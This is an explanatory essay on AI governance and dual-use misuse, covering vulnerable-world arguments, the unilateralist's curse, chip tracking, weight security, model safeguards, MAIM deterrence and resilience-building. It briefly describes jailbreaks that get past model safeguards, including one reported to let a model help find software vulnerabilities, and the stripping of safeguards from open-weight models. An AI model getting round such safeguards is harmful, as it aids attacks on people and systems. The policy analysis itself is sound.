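# Why AI governance is hard: dual-use threats from states, organisations and individuals that no single actor can stop

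## The argument that no single actor can stop the threat

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of its difficulty comes from dual use. A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses, often through the same capability, so a government that bans it to prevent the harm also loses the benefit. Nuclear physics and microbiology raised this problem long before AI did. Many people who work on AI policy think the problem is harder with AI because its capabilities reach many kinds of actor and no single government or company can contain them. If they are right, societies need defences before attackers have these capabilities. Yet studying, testing or building a dangerous capability to defend against it, which is called preparedness research, can create or spread the danger.

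Software security is a simple example. Large programs nearly always contain vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider do something the makers did not intend. An AI system that finds vulnerabilities by reading code helps both the company that wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to exploit them, because both need the same search. *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution essay by Chan, describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) searching for flaws in parallel and writing custom code to get past a target's defences. A bank's security team could use the same agents to check the bank's own systems.

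Researchers use AI tools to design viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells. Chan lists vector-design and protein-engineering tools among the especially high-risk ones, because a malicious actor might use them to make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal.

Most of these systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the program on large amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes far more computing than running it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the developers to refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model or modify it, including by removing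 its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### States, organisations and individuals

States have the most resources and can pay for laboratories, intelligence services and years of work. Their motives are mostly familiar ones such as security, territory and influence. They also have a great deal to lose, so the threat of retaliation can deter them, but only if others can tell who attacked. Qi Haotian, in a reply published with Chan's essay, counts the difficulty of attribution among the main sources of AI risk, especially in cyber operations. Chan worries that a private group could disguise its attack as the work of another country.

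Organisations vary much more. Criminal groups want money, so they have some reason to avoid an attack destructive enough to bring a state's full force against them. Terrorist groups may want mass death. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Companies are also a concern, mainly because they hold dangerous capabilities. They train the models, and they can publish the weights or have them stolen. Courts, regulators and customers can put pressure on companies in ways they can't on a terrorist cell.

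Individuals have the fewest resources and are the hardest to deter as a class. The motives Bostrom lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and the wish to see what would happen. Most people with these motives lack the skill to act on them effectively, which is why uplift, the amount AI adds to what an attacker could do without it, matters so much for this group. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a lone amateur could gain far more from a model that supplies expertise.

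The boundaries between states, organisations and individuals are loose. Qi points out that models, data, talent and cloud computing cross borders, and that private firms and individual developers often sit between state regulation and private use.

### The argument in steps

1. AI models have, or will come to have, capabilities that would substantially help someone plan a mass-casualty biological attack or a crippling cyberattack.
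2. Those capabilities spread to more actors over time, a process known as proliferation.
3. Some of the actors who hold them will attack.
4. One successful attack may be catastrophic.
5. No one government or company controls all the holders.
6. Defences therefore have to come first, before the capability is widespread.

The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough bad actors exist for us to expect attempts, and that present institutions cannot reliably stop them. But she disagrees that the only answer is strict nonproliferation, which means keeping the capability from certain actors indefinitely. She would rather use the "adaptation buffer", the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available, to build resilience,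 meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whoever has the capability. So people can agree on all five premises and still disagree about what "defences" should mean.

All five premises are empirical, but some are easier to check than others. Researchers can test for dangerous capability by comparing what people manage with and without a model. They can track proliferation by timing how long a given ability takes to appear in cheaper or openly available models. The policy concern is what Toner calls a fixed-capability target, a set level of ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that stays dangerous however far the frontier has since moved. The claim that some holders will attack rests on a few historical cases and much judgement about motives. Calling an attack "catastrophic" requires both a forecast of the damage and a judgement about how much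 damage deserves the word. Under present institutions, nobody controls all the holders. That could change, but Michael O'Hanlon, also replying to Chan, notes that biological laboratories and computers are harder to regulate than traditional weapons because they lack a large, distinctive physical footprint.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if effective defences exist, take longer to build than the capability takes to spread, and are worth their cost. A country that could build a good defence within a week of the first attack would have little need to hurry. If no defence worked, the remaining options would be nonproliferation and restraint (deliberately delaying, limiting or forgoing the development or release of a capability).

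### The weakest link

Economists have studied situations in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, dropped the usual assumption that the amount of a public good (one that everybody enjoys, whether or not they contributed) is the sum of what people contribute. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution. The standard example is a low island where each family builds the dike along its own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours built theirs. Under his best-shot rule, the community gets the largest individual contribution, so one good enough effort protects everybody.

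Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, used the same distinction to sort international problems. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives the examples of an asteroid, which one capable country could divert by building a missile system, and polio, which can be eradicated only if every country takes part. Other problems, such as repairing the ozone layer, need the combined effort of many countries but can be solved even if a few stay out.

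One actor can solve some of the problems that AI misuse creates, but others require action from many. One company can write the patch for its own software, and one laboratory can design a vaccine that the whole world uses. Every hospital and water utility still has to install the patch itself. If ten developers withhold a dangerous model but an eleventh publishes an equivalent, attackers will use the eleventh's. Chan calls this seeking out of the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage".

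Hirshleifer's economic theory seems encouraging, since it predicts that people undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more severely. Nobody can leave a weakest-link job to others, because the others' work counts for nothing if one's own falls short. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction experimentally and found strong support for it.

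Hirshleifer's result depends on everyone wanting the good and being able to supply their share. According to Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, and the money was hard to raise even though the worldwide benefits of eradication exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. With AI misuse, the shared aim is missing as well, because some of the people whose restraint matters want the attack to succeed. Hirshleifer's result does not carry over to this kind of contest, which Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) model in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* by setting the defenders' weakest effort against the attackers' strongest.

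The number of actors matters too, and some simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that *n* actors hold a dangerous capability and that each has a probability *p* of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each actor's annual probability *p* is 0.1%, ten actors give a total risk of about 1% a year, and 1,000 actors give about 63%. Removing one of the 1,000 lowers the total by about 0.04 percentage points. Removing 500 still leaves a risk of about 39%, as does halving *p* for all 1,000.

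These figures are illustrative; nobody knows the true value of *p*. The formula also assumes that the actors' chances of success are independent, which is probably a poor assumption. If all 1,000 face the same difficult laboratory step, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives. The formula also treats every actor as equally dangerous. If one actor instead has a 50% chance of success and the other 999 have 0.01% each, the chance of at least one success is about 55%, and stopping that one actor brings it below 10%. The argument is therefore strongest where the danger is spread thinly over many people whom nobody can identify in advance. Where a few known groups account for most of the danger, ordinary police and intelligence work can reduce it substantially.

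### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, took this argument to its extreme. He pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that there was no easier way. In the imaginary history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the easy method and wants to keep it secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret. Other scientists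 would eventually discover the method anyway.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and they have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other. People also have the usual wide range of motives, and an "apocalyptic residual" of actors would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

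The harder a weapon is to make, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That might not threaten civilisation, but it would if the same year's work produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. In his "safe first strike" case, a technology rewards whichever state attacks first, and ordinary fear and self-interest are enough to cause disaster without any apocalyptic motive. He thinks one actor being more cautious may not help much in that case and would do practically nothing about mass destruction by individuals. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual even if every attacker is certain to be caught.

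Bostrom's remaining general remedies are extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them. As an example of such policing, he describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the system's downsides because he considers them well known. He also has a milder proposal, "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. He calls the hypothesis itself an open question, but holds that nobody should be confident it is false.

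The main objection is that the evidence for a growing danger is thin. Robin Hanson writes in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, though people often say they can. He also worries that policy built around very unlikely, extreme scenarios will be bad policy, as lawyers worry about law built around extreme cases. His first point does not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns what some future technology would do and does not assert a trend. But it weakens the case for acting on the hypothesis now, because a government asked to accept permanent surveillance can reasonably want to see that the danger is growing.

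In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković presents his comments as additions to Bostrom's framework, but they also cast doubt on Bostrom's remedy. He argues that technologies build on one another in ways that researchers can map, so nobody has to draw from the urn blindly. He also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarian rule helps to radicalise the people in it. If that is right, a heavy surveillance state might produce some of the attackers it was meant to catch. But his central illustration comes from a novel, so this is more a conjecture to test than a finding.

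### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can cause a similar problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members care only about the common good, and in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to be wrong.

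The mathematics is the same as before, except that *p* is now the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In the worked example, the action has a true value of −1, and each agent's error in estimating that value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

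Their historical cases include the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The situation is much the same with the weights of a dangerous model, because any developer that has such a model can publish its weights, and the others cannot undo it.

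Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They might share their reasoning first, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975. Giving every party a veto would not solve the problem, because the most pessimistic member would then decide for everyone. Sharing information also has a limit, because the information itself may be dangerous.

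One objection is that many people in history have acted alone and been right. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against it. They answer that such successes may be more memorable than failures, and that even if acting alone has done good overall, this may be because other pressures discouraged it too strongly. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, replies that those pressures still exist, from conformity to the punishment of dissenters. It adds that the potential harms of weapons technology are widely understood, and that altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor there. This point is fair for attackers but weaker for developers and researchers, who may sincerely disagree about whether a given release helps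 defenders more than attackers.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often already correct for it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. He thought smaller companies had less need to worry, since regulators could deal with a harmful product after the fact. Open-weight release weakens that argument, because a regulator can punish the company but copies of the model remain in circulation.

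## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers

The argument for nonproliferation starts from the fact that retaliation can deter most governments but may not deter a group that wants mass death. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* on this difference. They expect great powers to restrain one another through threats, which influence what a state intends to do. They want all states to work together to keep the capability itself from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

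Hendrycks and colleagues would decide whether to restrict a dual-use technology by its offence-defence balance, meaning whether it helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, they would let it spread freely. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, they call the choice debatable. They want firm limits only where attackers gain more and the harm could grow into a catastrophe, as with engineered pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. A new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. Water and power companies may run software with known flaws for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend. Their case for keeping capabilities from attackers is therefore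 weaker for targets that defenders can patch quickly.

They give Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group that threats would not have stopped. Despite having limited expertise, the group released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think a similar group with expert help from AI could do far worse. Rival governments would both suffer from such an attack, especially a biological one, since pathogens spread across borders. This shared interest has led rivals to cooperate before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Nunn–Lugar programme helped to contain the unsecured uranium and chemical weapons left in Russia.

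### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers: tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, each of which must be made, sold and shipped. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat these chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits, and satellites would look for undeclared sites. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country it is in, so its built-in software could shut it down if it had crossed a border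 without permission.

Tracking chips would make it hard for a terrorist group to train its own dangerous model or to run thousands of copies of someone else's. It would do little to stop a person from downloading a finished model and running one copy. As evidence for this approach, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This supports the idea that more chips produce more capable models, but it does not show that reaching a given level of capability will always take as many chips as it does now.

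Chip tracking needs the cooperation of manufacturers, data-centre owners and every country that the chips pass through. It also needs the cooperation of China, which has less reason to help run a tracking system if the same system keeps chips out of Chinese hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want China to guard its chips against terrorists, but their own example of smuggling is a firm in Singapore that illegally sends its chips on to China.

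Securing the weights is meant to prevent theft, leaks and deliberate publication. A company can limit which employees have access, watch for insiders who might leak, and layer its defences so that one failure does not expose the weights. Governments can help vet staff and share what their intelligence agencies know about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, and every developer able to build such a model would have to comply.

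They would protect the weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against the most capable states. They argue that security strong enough to stop those states could take years and would drive away talent, because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also regard theft by a superpower as less dangerous than publication, since terrorists are far more likely than superpowers to make bioweapons. This ranking is reasonable, but theft by a state can lead to publication, because the stolen copy is only as safe as the security of the foreign intelligence service that holds it.

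The remaining option is to put safeguards on models that developers run on their own servers. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal processing involves weapons. They can also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need gets access that an anonymous user does not. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. They would also make developers partly liable, by default, when someone misuses a model to cause great harm.

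None of these safeguards has to be perfect if there are several. If three safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten and their failures are independent, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten still gets through. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone succeeded. This is encouraging, although a person who finds a working method can share it. This approach also requires every developer with a comparable model to cooperate, and the safeguards offer almost no protection once a model's weights are public.

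Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that its purpose is to allow time to build resilience. Their position is therefore closer to Helen Toner's than the usual debate suggests. Critics of nonproliferation add, however, that it becomes more intrusive the longer it continues.

### Threatening rival states with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the United States and China can keep advanced AI from each other. They fear that a great power will be the first to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might use it to develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project, and probably has the means, because a large AI project depends on data centres, power supplies and staff that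 a foreign government can spy on or disrupt.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threats escalate from espionage to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They would also discourage governments from fortifying data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

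*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) responds to critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), several of whom raise problems with detection. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, Jason Ross Arnold warns that states can see little of one another's AI work, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. David Abecassis argues that automated AI research might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They add that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. They are right that the problem exists without MAIM, but the inspections help only if rivals accept them, and until then each side has to rely on its spies.

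Thresholds for deterrence are hard to set because AI research becomes automated by degrees, whereas a nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement, but they deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Vague threats can therefore coexist with restraint, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

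The critics also worry about escalation. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down, because protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time away from research. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes and so does not need to survive an attack or prove who carried one out. These replies address some of the objections, but they do not make the target less likely to retaliate. Delaney thinks the risk of retaliation might deter China, especially from physical strikes on American soil, where AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the military that an attack could look larger than China intended.

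Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He puts 70% on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he puts 60% on China carrying out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then 60% on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give

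0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

He thinks each step is more likely than not, but that the whole sequence has only about a one-in-four chance. The figures are personal judgements, and someone who gave each step 80% would get about 51% for the whole sequence.

The case for denying terrorists access to dangerous capabilities does not depend on MAIM working, but the two policies are in tension over security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM has reason to oppose the strongest possible protection for AI companies, because rivals need to be able to see what those companies are doing.

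### What carries over from nuclear control

Much of this programme borrows from nuclear policy. Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan in the Brookings essays, says nuclear terrorism was controlled because states restricted the critical materials, governments took responsibility for firms and individuals on their territory, and the major powers agreed that it was unacceptable. He does not think the same system would work for AI, because models, computing and data are spread across civilian industry.

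In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and frontier AI, which is that both need inputs few actors have enough of. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. The United States and China together hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing for AI. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is also hard to hide, as a nuclear plant is, though a computer running a single downloaded copy of a model is easy to hide.

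Chips are still a weaker control point than uranium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and argues that competitors will eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. The commentary concludes that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede nearly the same thing, so the practical dispute is about how long the delay will last and what governments do with the time.

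Klyman and Piliero say AI lacks the line between civilian and military use that nuclear technology has. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from its fuel. That lets the United States make nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich their own. An AI system that helps chemists design drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Nuclear technology is also harder to move undetected. Intelligence agencies can notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, but not the copying of a published model. Private companies also do most AI development. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

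The AI Frontiers commentary adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This contrast is fair for economic and military power but less convincing for misuse, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen stays dangerous even after better models appear, just as an old bomb does.

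The nuclear comparison therefore works fairly well for controlling who can build a frontier model, but badly for controlling one that somebody has already released. Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into rules of behaviour like the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. Such rules can restrain governments, but a terrorist group has no reason to follow them.

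### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government, acting alone, tried to deny access to two models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model and had a limited release. Fable 5, launched that week, was the same underlying model with extra safeguards for public use. It was set up to pass certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

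According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to ensure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

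The government relied on its export-control powers. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, written for Bloomberg, reports that the Commerce Department sent a private letter requiring Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access. The order could apply to people already in the country because export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

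The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that would let Fable 5 help find software vulnerabilities. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, so it was objecting to how the government had used that power. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended putting national security ahead of commercial interests.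 Neither side was neutral, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

The government soon backed down in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected, government-approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deal with the models' security risks and agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

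The order shows how quickly a government can cut off a model while its developer still holds the weights. Such a control can also be crude. Nationality is a poor guide to who intends an attack, because a rule based on it blocks a foreign researcher at Anthropic but not an American criminal. Everyone ended up losing access for more than two weeks, including any customers who were using the models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, attackers could have used those models instead. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at Washington's request, but it had no equivalent power over developers abroad.

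### What American and Chinese experts propose

The essays by Chan and his respondents come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on model outputs about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This would leave attackers fewer lax systems to use. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their requests and patterns of behaviour, and to set up hotlines so that neither government mistakes a private group's attack for an attack by the other.

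The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. Klyman and Piliero recall that it shared permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were locked. Safeguards against the biological misuse of AI models would also make both sides safer, and neither country has to give up an advantage to adopt them.

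Sharing information about attackers is more delicate, because records that would help another government recognise a dangerous request could also reveal a method of attack or show how closely a company watches its users. Qi Haotian's advice to begin with small, well-defined steps makes sense here. He suggests that countries first adopt basic safeguards on chemical and biological outputs in parallel, while regulators hold limited technical exchanges and experts work through scenarios together. He also warns that poorer countries will have less reason to support these measures if they hold back those countries' legitimate use of AI.

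O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough unless the major powers stop turning advanced technologies against one another. Zheng also doubts they will be enough, because attackers can use the least regulated system anywhere. He would have the two countries agree on a few unacceptable uses and then take those limits to the United Nations. As evidence that this is possible, he cites their 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, though he admits it was largely symbolic. That agreement also covered only what the two governments would do themselves. A limit on misuse by private groups would require each government to police its own companies, laboratories and citizens, and the other would need some way to check that it had.

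## The case for building resilience before capabilities spread

Helen Toner's objection to long-term nonproliferation starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of AI ability, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive. She writes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few very large projects, but a policy against misuse targets a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford to reach each year.

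Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the plants able to enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the controls would intrude on more people and stop fewer of the dangerous ones. Toner expects the same to happen with chip tracking, model weight security and safeguards if governments rely on them indefinitely.

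Toner criticises some supporters of open-weight models for ending the argument there. If denial fails and the capability is as dangerous as she believes, societies still need another form of protection.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative is to build defences during the adaptation buffer, before a foreseen capability becomes widely available. If *F* is the warning before the first model has the capability, and *L* is the lag between that model and widely available equivalents, the buffer is

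*B* = *F* + *L*.

Suppose that on 1 January researchers predict that a frontier model will be able to break into the control systems of water utilities within three months. The model arrives on 1 April, and anyone can download an equivalent from 1 September. By then, defenders have had eight months to prepare. If securing the utilities takes 12 months, attackers will have the capability for four months before the defences are complete.

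Forecasting the capability four months earlier would close the gap. So would delaying the downloadable equivalent by four more months, or finishing the defensive work in eight months instead of 12. A combination of smaller changes would also close it, such as two months of extra warning, one month of extra delay and one month saved on the work.

Companies can give better warning by testing how much their models help people with dangerous tasks. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its own models as close to that point. But earlier forecasts tend to be less reliable, so some of the money would be spent on threats that never arrive. Measures that help against many kinds of attack, such as offline backups, reduce this waste.

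Toner also supports a limited delay. She values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. But one developer cannot guarantee that delay. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

Withholding a dangerous AI system can also give attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this situation. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital probably cannot. But release would also equip opportunistic attackers who have no other route to the capability, so Commey does not conclude that release is better.

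One remedy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. In Commey's model, this gives them a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* the length of the private period in years. If both rates are constant, the chance of success is

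*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*).

Commey's baseline value for *λ* is 0.95 a year, which means that sophisticated attackers take a little over a year on average. If defenders also need a year on average and the model stays private for eight months, defenders succeed about 37% of the time. Keeping the model private forever raises this only to about 51%, because attackers may still steal or build an equivalent. Halving the defenders' average time to six months, with the same eight-month private period, raises their chance of success from 37% to about 58%. The rates are assumptions, but the calculation shows why a longer delay is a poor substitute for faster defensive work.

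Toner's suggestions for that work include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Against pandemics, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and investing in treatments that work on many viruses. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

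She also concedes that very fast progress could defeat her strategy. If societies had to handle several new threats within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." For example, if a new dangerous capability appeared every four months and each defence took a year to build, three defence programmes would always be under way, competing for the same engineers and officials. A new technique might also turn models already in circulation into much better hackers, leaving no lag. Very fast progress would make denying access less effective too, because equivalent models would appear sooner. Her concession therefore supports slowing the frontier more than it supports permanent controls on access.

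### From capability to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding defences. It compares the problem to climate change, where mitigation reduces emissions and adaptation reduces the harm from the warming that still happens. In its framework, a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Policies can act before each stage. Limits on development and spread change the capability itself. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given. It consists of avoidance (making dangerous use harder or less attractive), defence (stopping the use from causing the initial harm) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards).

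One of their examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid shows how the stages fit together. A company develops a model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities, though it could train the model to refuse such requests. The capability spreads as the company gives more people access, which it could do in steps. A terrorist group then uses the model against a power company. International agreements to track and prosecute such groups might deter it, and better detection might catch the intruders early. The initial harm is the power cut, which the power company may prevent if it has already used AI tools to find and patch the flaws. The impact includes deaths in hospitals and losses to businesses. Backup generators, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid and compensation schemes would all reduce it.

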